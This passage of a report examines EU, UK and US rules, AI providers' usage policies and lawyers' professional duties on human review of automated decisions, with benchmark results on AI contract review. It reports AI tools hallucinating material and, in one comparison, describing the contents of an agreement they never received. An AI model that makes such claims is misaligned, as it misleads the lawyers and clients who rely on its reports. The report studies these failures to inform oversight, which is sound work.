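Borrowers in the EU have a more immediate remedy. Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. Under Article 18, a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment and of the logic and risks of the processing. The consumer can also give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell her if it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

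The word "involves" means that these duties apply even when the decision is not fully automated, so the lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the score. The directive mostly covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes ordinary mortgages.

The UK, by contrast, has replaced its general restriction on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, came into force on 5 February 2026. DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) gives that date for the main changes under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the safeguards, organisations must give people information about significant decisions, let them make representations, and allow them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health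 or ethnic origin.

The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the change to allow automated decisions in many circumstances. The quality of the appeal now matters more to the people affected, because software may reject them before any human looks at their case. Another part of the Act, in force since 19 June 2026, helps a little. According to Stevens & Bolton, organisations must acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay.

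The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses.

### The United States

US federal law has long required reasons for credit denials without requiring human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, so here too an explanation has to be faithful. Businesses also have these rights. A company with more than $1 million in annual revenue can obtain written reasons if it asks within 60 days of learning of the refusal.

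California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people beforehand and explain on request how the technology worked and how they used its output. They must also let people opt out, with exceptions, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The business may leave trade secrets out of its explanation, whereas the CJEU would have the business submit them to a court or an authority.

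California's SB 947, signed in September 2026 and effective from July 2027, covers automated decisions at work. It follows SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025. SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations or the worker's own output.

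Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. It would have given people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The state has since revised it as the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, but the detailed rules were still an interim draft on 6 October 2026. In a comment published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asked the state to distinguish between the factors behind a system's output and the organisation's reasons for acting on it. For instance, a hiring tool might rank an applicant low because of an employment gap, while the employer rejects her because it interviews only the top fifty. Thornhill also wants protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

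### How the law identifies a rubber stamp

The laws differ in whether human involvement removes a decision from their scope and in what they expect of the person involved.

| Law | Can human involvement take a decision outside the rule? | What the person must do or have |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless the decision-maker draws strongly on an automated score | Authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all relevant data (regulators' guidelines) |
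| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Yes, if it is "meaningful" | No full definition, but the extent of profiling is relevant |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Generally no | Competence, training, authority and support, with the means to override or stop the system |
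| Directive 2023/2225, Article 18 | No | Review of the assessment and decision at the consumer's request |
| Regulation B | No | No human review required |

Under the guidelines on Article 22, which European regulators adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. California's test is easier to apply because it describes what the reviewer has to do. For example, a loan officer who can overrule the software but sees only a score and a button does not count as human involvement under the California test, because she has no other information to analyse. Her review would probably fail under the European guidelines too.

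The UK position is less certain. Section 80 of the 2025 Act, which inserted the new articles, leaves "meaningful" largely undefined and lets ministers specify cases that do or do not qualify. In *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, Travers Smith contrasts a reviewer who has discretion to alter the decision with one who rubber-stamps it, and expects the regulator to publish more guidance. Discretion alone seems too weak a test, because the loan officer with the score and the button has complete discretion but no way to tell when to use it.

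The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it requires human oversight rather than exempting systems that have it. But under Article 6(3), some Annex III systems can fall outside the high-risk category if they do not materially influence decisions, for example because they only carry out a narrow procedural task. A provider may therefore argue that its tool only prepares the file for a person who decides. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for this exemption.

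All these tests concern the conditions of the review, such as the reviewer's powers, training and information. None sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. An organisation could therefore meet them by giving a competent reviewer full authority, the complete file and plenty of time, even if that reviewer misses most of the errors. A regulator that wanted better evidence of whether review works could ask how often reviewers change outputs, how long they spend on each one, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

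### Which contract reviews do these laws cover?

The review of clause 14.2 and Schedule 3 falls outside nearly all of these provisions. The GDPR protects natural persons, and the customer is a company. The contract concerns a service that will hold individuals' data, but the tool's finding that liability is uncapped is not a decision about any of those individuals. Annex III of the AI Act does not list commercial supply contract review, and the review does not involve an application for credit or a job. The company could let the software approve the contract without human review and not breach any provision in the table.

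This gap exists because these laws mainly protect people who cannot negotiate with the organisation that judges them, whereas companies are assumed to be able to hire lawyers, demand warranties or walk away. That assumption is fair for two large firms, but less so for a six-person business that is offered a supplier's standard terms and can afford an AI tool but not a lawyer. Such a business has to rely mostly on contract law and on whatever the AI tool's supplier has promised.

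The position changes if the other party is an individual. A freelance designer is still a natural person under the GDPR when she trades, as were the drivers who complained about Uber. Article 22 may well apply if a platform's software checks her contract against the platform's playbook and automatically ends her access to work because her terms conflict with it. In employment, the AI Act covers systems intended to make decisions about hiring, promotion, dismissal or the terms of a working relationship. That includes a tool that reads a worker's contract and performance record and recommends dismissal, but probably not one that only checks whether a draft employment contract contains the required holiday clause.

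A bank might use a language model to read a loan applicant's tenancy agreement and existing loan contracts and estimate what she can afford to repay. This is both contract review and part of a creditworthiness assessment. The consumer credit directive would entitle her to an explanation and a review on request, even if an employee made the final decision. If the bank bought the estimate from a software company and drew strongly on it, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the software company might also have made an automated decision. If the applicant is a company, the EU rules mostly do not apply, but in the United States Regulation B would still entitle it to reasons for the decision.

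The AI Act most clearly applies to a dispute between two companies when a court or arbitrator uses AI to help decide it. Annex III lists AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Suppose the customer suffers its £2 million data breach and takes the supplier to arbitration in the EU in 2028. If the arbitrator uses a new AI system to decide whether Schedule 3 overrides clause 14.2, Articles 14 and 26 should apply. Those articles would not apply to the parties' lawyers if they put the same question to an ordinary contract-review tool.

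## What do AI companies and lawyers' professional rules require?

A company that uses AI to review a supply contract may have no statutory duty to have a person check the result. But it has accepted the AI provider's terms, and its lawyers must follow their profession's rules. Like the statutes, providers' terms mostly protect individuals, so the professional rules matter more for most business contracts.

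### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a "high-risk" recommendation before an individual receives it as advice or an organisation uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate output in the relevant field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The organisation must also tell the individual that it used AI, though it need not name Claude.

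The policy lists eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal disputes or immigration status. Legal advice covers advising individuals on their rights or obligations and preparing documents for them to sign or file. The policy does not require an explanation in any of these areas. A landlord who rejects a tenant must tell her that AI was involved, but does not have to say why it ranked her below the other applicants.

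Several uses are exempt, including general information, internal research that is not the final recommendation, and applying a fixed rule without the model making any judgement about the individual. Some favourable decisions need no review either. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full, but a person must review a refusal or a partial payment. This saves reviewers time on claims that the claimant has no reason to dispute. The exemption does not extend to loans, perhaps because approving a loan the borrower cannot afford can harm the borrower.

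The policy also exempts "business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual". The review of clause 14.2 fits this description, so the customer would not breach the policy by relying on the report without reading it. If the customer were a freelance designer and an advice service used Claude to tell her that the supplier's liability was unlimited, a qualified person would have to review that advice first. It is less clear whether the requirements cover arbitration between two companies. The list includes recommending the outcome of an "arbitral matter", but according to the policy, the requirements are meant to protect individuals.

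Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applied the safeguards only to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A software firm that sold credit assessments to a bank could have argued that its output went to another business. The current policy covers those assessments because they are about an individual, even if that person never sees them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, but this one seems to widen the rule.

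Anthropic's written enforcement terms have become stricter. The company used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation, and can now act when it suspects one (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). But it will rarely be able to see whether a customer's reviewer read the output or just clicked "approve".

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a shorter rule. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, ban "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers any step, including making a transaction or submitting a form, that materially affects "a person's rights", their safety, their access to essential services or something else of similar importance to them. The twelve sensitive areas include law, credit, employment, education and medicine.

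A year earlier, OpenAI's *Usage policies* applied the ban to high-stakes "decisions". The change to "actions" suits AI agents, which can accept terms or submit forms on a user's behalf. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI had already told users not to automate investment trades, and not to make automated decisions in areas such as credit and housing without human involvement.

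The current policy does not define human review. It does not require the reviewer to be qualified or to have the authority to change the output, and it does not require anyone to tell the affected person about the AI. A company could therefore argue that a bare confirmation step is enough.

If an OpenAI model marks clause 14.2 as acceptable and a manager decides whether to sign, the model has not automated an action. An agent that accepts the supplier's terms by itself has carried out a transaction, and whether the ban applies depends on whether "a person's rights" includes a company's. Lawyers often treat companies as persons, but the ban appears under the heading "Empower people", beside a statement about people's control over their lives and communities, so it may protect only individuals. A cautious company would assume that the ban applies, since having someone read the terms before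 the agent accepts them costs little compared with a dispute.

OpenAI has a second rule for professional advice. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* quotes the 2025 version, which banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The 2026 version bans building or offering tools that give such advice to others. So a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease doesn't break the rule, but a company that sells a lease-advice chatbot without involving a lawyer does. The tenant gets no human review, although she may be less able than the company to spot a mistake.

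Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as updated in December 2024, forbids making automated decisions without human supervision in high-risk areas such as employment, healthcare, finance and law if those decisions materially harm individual rights. "Supervision" is looser than Anthropic's wording, because someone could supervise a system without reviewing each decision.

### What the companies tell their models

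The companies also publish documents on how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said models should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

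In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how likely it is to be right. Claude's reasoning before an answer may be exploratory, but it should reflect what drives Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also asks Claude to take special care before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point.

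A model that behaved this way could have helped with clause 14.2. If it received only the main body of the contract, and that text mentioned schedules, it should have replied that it had not seen the schedules and that they might contain a cap. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and training may not achieve it.

An AI tool's stated confidence can be badly wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) put 60 cases on Indian contract law to three AI tools and measured how often each was wrong with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, 15% for Perplexity, and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI's confident errors often came from applying rules that had since been amended, yet it rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer should not skip a check because an answer sounds confident.

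### Opinion 512 and Part 161

In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which individual states adapt into their own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and may draw on other people's expertise to do so. They must also verify the tool's output to a degree appropriate to the tool and the task.

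Unlike most of the provisions discussed so far, the opinion covers ordinary contract work. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina that similarly directs lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before they use it for clients.

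New York's court system adopted a rule on AI in court filings, 22 NYCRR Part 161, in March 2026, and it took effect on 1 June. The rule permits AI use and contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. If a judge adopts the model rule, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not.

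Part 161 would apply to the clause 14.2 review only if the contract ended up in a New York court. Even then, a lawyer could meet the duty to exclude fabricated material without finding the error, because the quotation from clause 14.2 is genuine. The broader duty of careful review might lead the lawyer to find it, but it does not specify what to look for.

The model rule also binds people who represent themselves, who are probably the least able to comply. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for legal problems. A minority described checking the advice, for instance by comparing several models. Most people did not mention checking, though some of them may have done it without writing about it.

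### Do the rules demand evidence that nobody has?

Williams argues that lawyers cannot follow these rules as written, because doing so requires knowledge that does not exist. To decide how much checking a task needs, a lawyer must know how often the tool fails at that task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. Existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at the time of testing. They do not grade the severity of errors or measure how easily reviewers notice them, and their methods differ too much for a lawyer to compare the results.

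Williams finds that New York's legal institutions rely on procedure in place of this evidence. They recommend written policies, training, specialists, pilot projects and human review. The state bar association acknowledges in its ethics guidelines that independent benchmarks are unavailable, but still tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability. Legal aid organisations are advised to establish their own error rates, though they have little money for research. The court system approves tools for its own staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is good at any particular task.

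Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case from Mississippi, as an example of procedure failing. A law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing hallucinations anyway. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the task required. That seems too generous to the lawyer. If the hallucinations were invented authorities, as they often are in such cases, the lawyer only had to look them up and didn't need to know the AI's error rate to do so.

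The criticism applies more strongly to Opinion 512's permission to check less after a successful test. Suppose a lawyer tests a tool on 30 contracts and it misses nothing serious. A tool that misses a serious term in one contract in fifty would pass that test about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). If only two of the 30 contracts had a schedule that overrode the main clauses, she would learn almost nothing about the mistake that matters in our example. The supplier may also update the underlying model a month after the test.

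Williams points to electronic discovery as an example where better evidence is possible. In electronic discovery, software searches a large set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted its use for over a decade because researchers can have people label a sample of the documents and measure how many of the relevant ones the software found. Williams thinks this approach will not transfer easily to generative AI, partly because checking a generated document can take as much work as writing it.

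It could work for finding clauses in contracts, though, because experienced lawyers can label the terms that matter. Companies could pool a few thousand labelled contracts and publish how often each tool misses a liability cap. A lawyer would learn more from that figure than from the tool's overall recall.

### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers do not know where a tool fails, they may have to check everything. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that as AI makes legal work faster, the need to verify its output by hand grows correspondingly, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj bases this argument on AI's lack of transparency and on lawyers' duties of honesty and integrity, including the duty not to mislead a court.

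Suppose a lawyer takes three hours to read a contract without AI. With the tool, she spends half an hour reading its report and checking the passages it cites. That saves two and a half hours, but those checks would not reveal the cap in Schedule 3. To look for omissions, she must read the whole contract, and if that takes the remaining two and a half hours, she saves no time.

Whether she should skip the full reading depends on the stakes. At £200 an hour, skipping it saves £500. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a data breach over the life of the contract, and a missed cap would then cost the client £1.95 million. The expected cost of a missed cap is £97,500, so skipping the reading pays only if the chance that the tool has missed one is below about 1 in 195. She would need to test the tool on almost 600 contracts without a miss to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence. She could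 skip the reading for a routine confidentiality agreement where a missed term would cost £400 at most, even if she knew nothing about the tool's error rate.

So the paradox holds for only some contracts. This roughly matches the conclusion of a commentary in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that, in legal work generally, verification is a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work.

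The time a lawyer needs to check a tool's output also depends on what the tool reports. If it reports a £50,000 cap in Schedule 3, she can confirm this in a minute. If it reports that there is no cap, she has to look everywhere a cap might be to confirm this. The tool can therefore save a lot of time when it finds a problem, but it saves little when it reports no problems, unless she accepts that without checking.

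The evidence for the paradox is thin. Yuvaraj calls it a hypothesis in a summary for the University of Auckland, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that the paper offers no robust new data and that lawyers adopt AI to save time on parts of a file that they can choose. The objection is fair, but it does not show that lawyers who save time still check properly. AI can also be useful without saving time. A lawyer who runs the tool after reading the whole contract takes longer, but may catch a term she overlooked.

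### The case for simple duties

Regulators could reply to Williams that a simple duty works without measurement if someone enforces it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because courts have made the penalty for not checking outweigh the effort of checking. This is plausible, but the penalties do not deter everyone. Williams cites a database that had logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucination in legal matters.

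Rules may also work better than waiting for people to learn from experience. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed law students too, and those who had repeatedly encountered fabricated citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who never had. The survey does not show that the encounters caused the difference, since students who check more will also find more fabrications. If they did, a duty to look up every citation would make people check carefully without first having to encounter fabricated ones.

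A lawyer reviewing a contract could have similar duties, such as confirming that the tool received every attachment, reading the order-of-precedence clause herself, and searching the full text for "liability". Those checks would take minutes and would probably have exposed the cap in Schedule 3. A firm can write such a list knowing only that a kind of failure happens, but it needs to know how often the failure happens before it can safely let its lawyers check less. Williams's argument is therefore more damaging to Opinion 512, which allows less checking, than to the part of New York's model rule that forbids fabricated authorities.

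However, simple duties are harder to enforce for contracts than for court filings. An opposing lawyer has good reason to look up a suspicious citation and tell the judge. The supplier has no such reason to tell its customer about Schedule 3, and unless there is a data breach, nobody may ever discover that the customer's lawyer did not read it.

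## How often is AI wrong about contracts, and which errors are hard to see?

In tests from November 2026, the best AI agent met 96% of the individual requirements for legal tasks but met every requirement on only 27% of the tasks. Lawyers also make many errors on similar tasks, though often of different kinds.

### Results from late 2026

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. Each task gives an AI agent a set of documents and requires a finished piece of work. In one public example, the agent must read the contracts of a company that is up for sale and report on the terms that restrict the transfer of each contract or apply when the company changes owner. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion that experts have listed. The tasks span 24 areas of law, so the scores measure performance on legal work in general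 rather than contract review alone.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranks 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks from this benchmark. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the criteria and passing 27.1% of the tasks. On mergers and acquisitions, where much of the work is reading contracts, it met 97.3% of the criteria.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also uses Harvey's tasks, but it gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination. A material hallucination is a statement that conflicts with the source documents or has no basis in them, and would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table gives results for five models at their highest settings.

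| Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the five, but its work averaged more than one misleading statement per task. A law firm choosing a tool by the first column alone would pick the one whose reports most need checking.

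The hallucination check probably explains much of the difference between the two rankings. Meta's Muse Wonder passed 23.8% of the tasks in Vals AI's test, which has no such check, but 10.0% in Artificial Analysis' test, where it averaged 0.89 material hallucinations per task. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely hallucinated and scored about the same in both tests (16.3% and 15.0%). But the two organisations also use different AI models as judges, which could explain some of the gap.

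Harvey has since added 500 tasks on the contract work of companies' own legal teams. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one in which the other side has returned a services agreement with new changes. One change raises its protection against data breaches above the general liability cap, and another adds a 50% fee for early termination. The agent must use earlier drafts, emails and the playbook to decide which changes to accept, negotiate, reject or refer to a person. It fails if it misses a single red flag. Harvey announced these tasks without publishing scores.

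### How 96% becomes 27%

Suppose an agent has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, and a task has 35 criteria. If failures are independent, the agent will meet all 35 only 27% of the time (0.963³⁵ ≈ 0.27). Real failures tend to cluster and real tasks vary in length, but the example shows how a tool can meet nearly all criteria and still leave a mistake in most of its reports.

Like recall, an average also gives every item the same weight, so a score of 96% can hide a missed liability cap.

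The all-or-nothing rule may be too harsh, since a lawyer can often use a report that lacks one minor point. Neither ranking includes a score for human lawyers, who might also fail many of the tasks. The pass rate is still the better guide for someone who plans to rely on a report without checking it, while the share of criteria met better shows a reader who will check it how much work the tool has done.

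### Finding clauses

Many contract tests measure the narrower skill of finding the text that answers a question. They often use the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), published in 2021. For CUAD, law students with 70 to 100 hours of training, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked the passages in real contracts that belong to each of 41 categories, such as governing law or caps on liability.

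*ContractEval* tested 19 models, none newer than mid-2025, on 4,128 questions about 102 of these contracts. For about 70% of the questions, the correct answer was "no related clause". For the rest, an answer counted as correct only if it included the whole marked passage, so quoting half of a clause counted as a miss.

Suppose a tool answers 100 such questions, and 30 of them have a relevant clause. The tool quotes the full clause for 21 of those 30. It also quotes something for 14 of the 70 questions that have no relevant clause.

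- Precision, the share of its quotations that are right, is 21/35, or 60%.
- Recall, the share of the relevant clauses that it finds, is 21/30, or 70%.
- F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.65.

F1 falls sharply if either precision or recall is low, so a tool cannot score well by quoting everything or by quoting almost nothing.

GPT-4.1 mini had the best F1 in ContractEval, at 0.644, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.641. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 had a precision of about 60% and a recall of about 69%, so it failed to quote roughly 31% of the relevant clauses correctly. It answered "no related clause" for only 7.1% of the relevant clauses, and for the other 24% or so it quoted the wrong passage or only part of the right one. A partial quotation often does little harm, because a lawyer who opens the contract at that point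 will see the rest of the clause.

A false "no related clause" is more dangerous than a wrong quotation because it gives the lawyer no passage to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this error 1.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.5%, but the rate was 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B, a small model that firms can run on their own computers. A low rate alone doesn't make a model accurate. Gemma 3 4B never made this error, but its F1 score was only 0.19 because most of what it quoted was wrong.

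Scores also vary widely across the 41 categories. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 on governing law, which most contracts state in a standard sentence. It scored close to zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property, and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing. The tool in the clause 14.2 example also got uncapped liability wrong. Strict scoring may have lowered these figures, and newer models may do better, but a buyer who saw only the overall F1 would not know that the model scored so low on some categories.

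### Judging what a clause means

After finding a clause, a tool has to decide whether it is acceptable. Malik and colleagues tested this with five real confidentiality agreements and 95 entries from a company's playbook. The company's legal team verified the correct answer to each of the 475 resulting questions.

When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a contract and a playbook entry and asked for a verdict, it was right 75.8% of the time. A tool that answered "compliant" every time would have been right 86.5% of the time without finding a single problem. (The paper elsewhere puts the share of compliant answers at roughly 70%, but its results for the individual contracts support the higher figure.)

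GPT-4.1 found most of the policy breaches but missed between 18% and 43% of them. Depending on the contract, between half and four-fifths of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who has to dismiss that many warnings may start to dismiss correct ones too.

PolicyGuard, the researchers' system of explicit rules, raised accuracy to 93.4% but still missed 34% of the breaches in its worst contract. That percentage is imprecise because the contract contained only five breaches, but it is another example of serious gaps despite high average accuracy.

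GPT-4.1's answers also varied when the researchers ran it ten times on the same questions, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. It answered 76.1% of the questions correctly on average, but only 69.1% correctly in all ten runs. PolicyGuard gave the same answer all ten times for 97% of the questions. A lawyer who tests a prompted model once may therefore get a better result than she can count on later.

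Tools do worst when they have to identify a risk that nobody has asked about. Shin (2026) tested this in *XLaw-JP-27B* with 93 clauses from Japanese government model contracts. Acting as a start-up's lawyer, each model had to list the risks in a clause proposed by the other side, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. Shin compared the answers with checklists of up to six points from the official commentary on the contracts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points, while the smaller open models covered 17% to 27%.

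One clause required a company to try to comply with trademark law when it used the start-up's brand. According to the commentary, the main danger is that anyone can apply to cancel the start-up's registration if the company misuses the trademark. Shin's model wrote a fluent review that discussed missing royalties, unclear scope and weak quality control but, unlike Claude Opus 5.5, never mentioned cancellation.

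The 47.5% figure is not an error rate, because the commentary includes many concerns specific to start-ups, such as a later sale of the company, some of which a competent lawyer might leave out. Shin did not test any lawyers. The score could also be too high, because Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checklists from the commentary and graded all the answers, including its own.

The same model scored 97.8% when it drafted whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. The list specified what each contract had to contain, whereas in the review the model had to work out itself what was missing or dangerous. A detailed playbook may help for the same reason, but only with the risks its writers anticipated.

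### How accurate are lawyers?

Vals AI compared lawyers with four legal AI tools in its first Legal AI Report, published in February 2025. An outsourcing company recruited the lawyers, who had two weeks to complete the work and did not know they were part of a study. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers, and an AI model graded the responses.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
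| Extracting information from documents | 71.1% | 75.1% |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Reviewing and proposing contract changes | 79.7% | 65.0% |

The lawyers scored low on questions partly because they gave short answers. When asked whether a contract allowed termination for breach, they correctly said that it did, but didn't mention that the other party sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All the AI tools mentioned this.

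The lawyers did better on contract changes. They easily found the one new clause marked in an agreement. One AI tool could not tell which text was new, and another found the clause but also reported many changes that nobody had made. This task had only 20 questions, and the report gives the better tool's score as 65.0% in one place and 59.4% in another, but the lawyers scored higher than both figures. AI companies could withdraw their results before publication, which probably made the tools look better overall.

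Both lawyers and tools struggled to give complete answers. One question asked for all the text that disclaimed warranties, which appeared in three separate clauses. Every tool found at least one, but none found all three. The hardest question required 40 pieces of information from three loan agreements. The best tool got 61.7% right, the lawyers 39.2% and the worst tool 11.7%.

These tools are now almost two years old, and no later test has replaced the comparison. Vals AI's second report covered legal research, not contracts (LawNext, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025).

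The AI tools in the first report answered between six and 80 times as fast as the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). In an earlier study by the software company Onit, *Better Call GPT* (2024), the fastest model reviewed contracts 77 times as fast as junior lawyers and 276 times as fast as outsourced reviewers, according to Blake's *Legal Tech AI Matches LPO Accuracy on Contract Review* (2026). GPT-4 matched the outsourced reviewers at deciding whether a contract contained a problem, with an F-score of 0.87, but was worse at locating the problem in the text. None of these speed figures includes the time a lawyer would need to check the tool's work.

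Lawyers also disagree about what a good answer is. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, had two legal experts grade 150 AI answers about contracts on five-point scales. The experts gave the same score for correctness 77% of the time, but for relevance, which covered both unnecessary material and critical omissions, they agreed only 53% of the time. When the experts instead assessed each point in an answer separately, agreement on correctness rose to 88%, but agreement on relevance was still only 54%. Experts can often check whether a statement is true by looking at the contract, but deciding whether an omission matters takes judgement. Small differences between tools on completeness therefore mean little unless several lawyers have agreed on what a complete answer contains.

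People and models also tend to make different mistakes. In *Contract Intelligence*, de la Roche (2025) of Harvey compared lawyers' answers with those of the company's tool on more than 4,000 data points. The lawyers made one-off slips, such as swapping the buyer and the seller or overlooking a phrase that changed a clause's meaning. The models' errors followed patterns. For example, when a side letter referred to a main agreement that the model had not received, the model sometimes made plausible claims about that agreement's contents, while the lawyers noted that it was missing. Harvey sells the tool and its own staff settled the disagreements, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison. If the pattern holds, a firm could learn which errors a tool tends to make and check for them, which is harder to do with one-off human slips.

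Contracts often contain errors before any AI tool reviews them. The 60 percent figure in *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) comes from Spellbook, another company that sells AI contract tools. A count of the errors that could have cost someone money would be more useful.

### Which errors are hardest to see?

A reviewer can notice some AI errors within seconds but would miss others even if she checked every quotation. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to notice, based on what she would have to do to catch each one.

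| Error | Example | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The quoted words appear nowhere in the contract | Search for the words |
| Real quotation, wrong reading | The tool treats an acceptable clause as a breach of the playbook | Read the passage and the playbook entry |
| Claim about an unseen document | The tool describes a main agreement that it never received | Compare the claim with the list of files |
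| False "no related clause" | The tool reports no limit on renewal, but there is one | Search the whole contract for that topic |
| Incomplete list | The tool reports one of three warranty disclaimers | Keep searching after finding a correct answer |
| Unmentioned legal risk | The tool does not mention that misuse could cancel a trademark | Know the law behind the clause |
| Missed interaction | The tool reports clause 14.2 but not the schedule that overrides it | Read both passages and connect them |

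An incomplete list of related clauses is harder to notice than a false "no related clause" because the reviewer sees a real quotation and has less reason to keep looking. An unmentioned legal risk may be the hardest error to notice for someone who does not know the relevant law, but a specialist can spot it by reading a single clause. Even a specialist can miss an interaction between clauses if she reads them separately, because each may look normal by itself.

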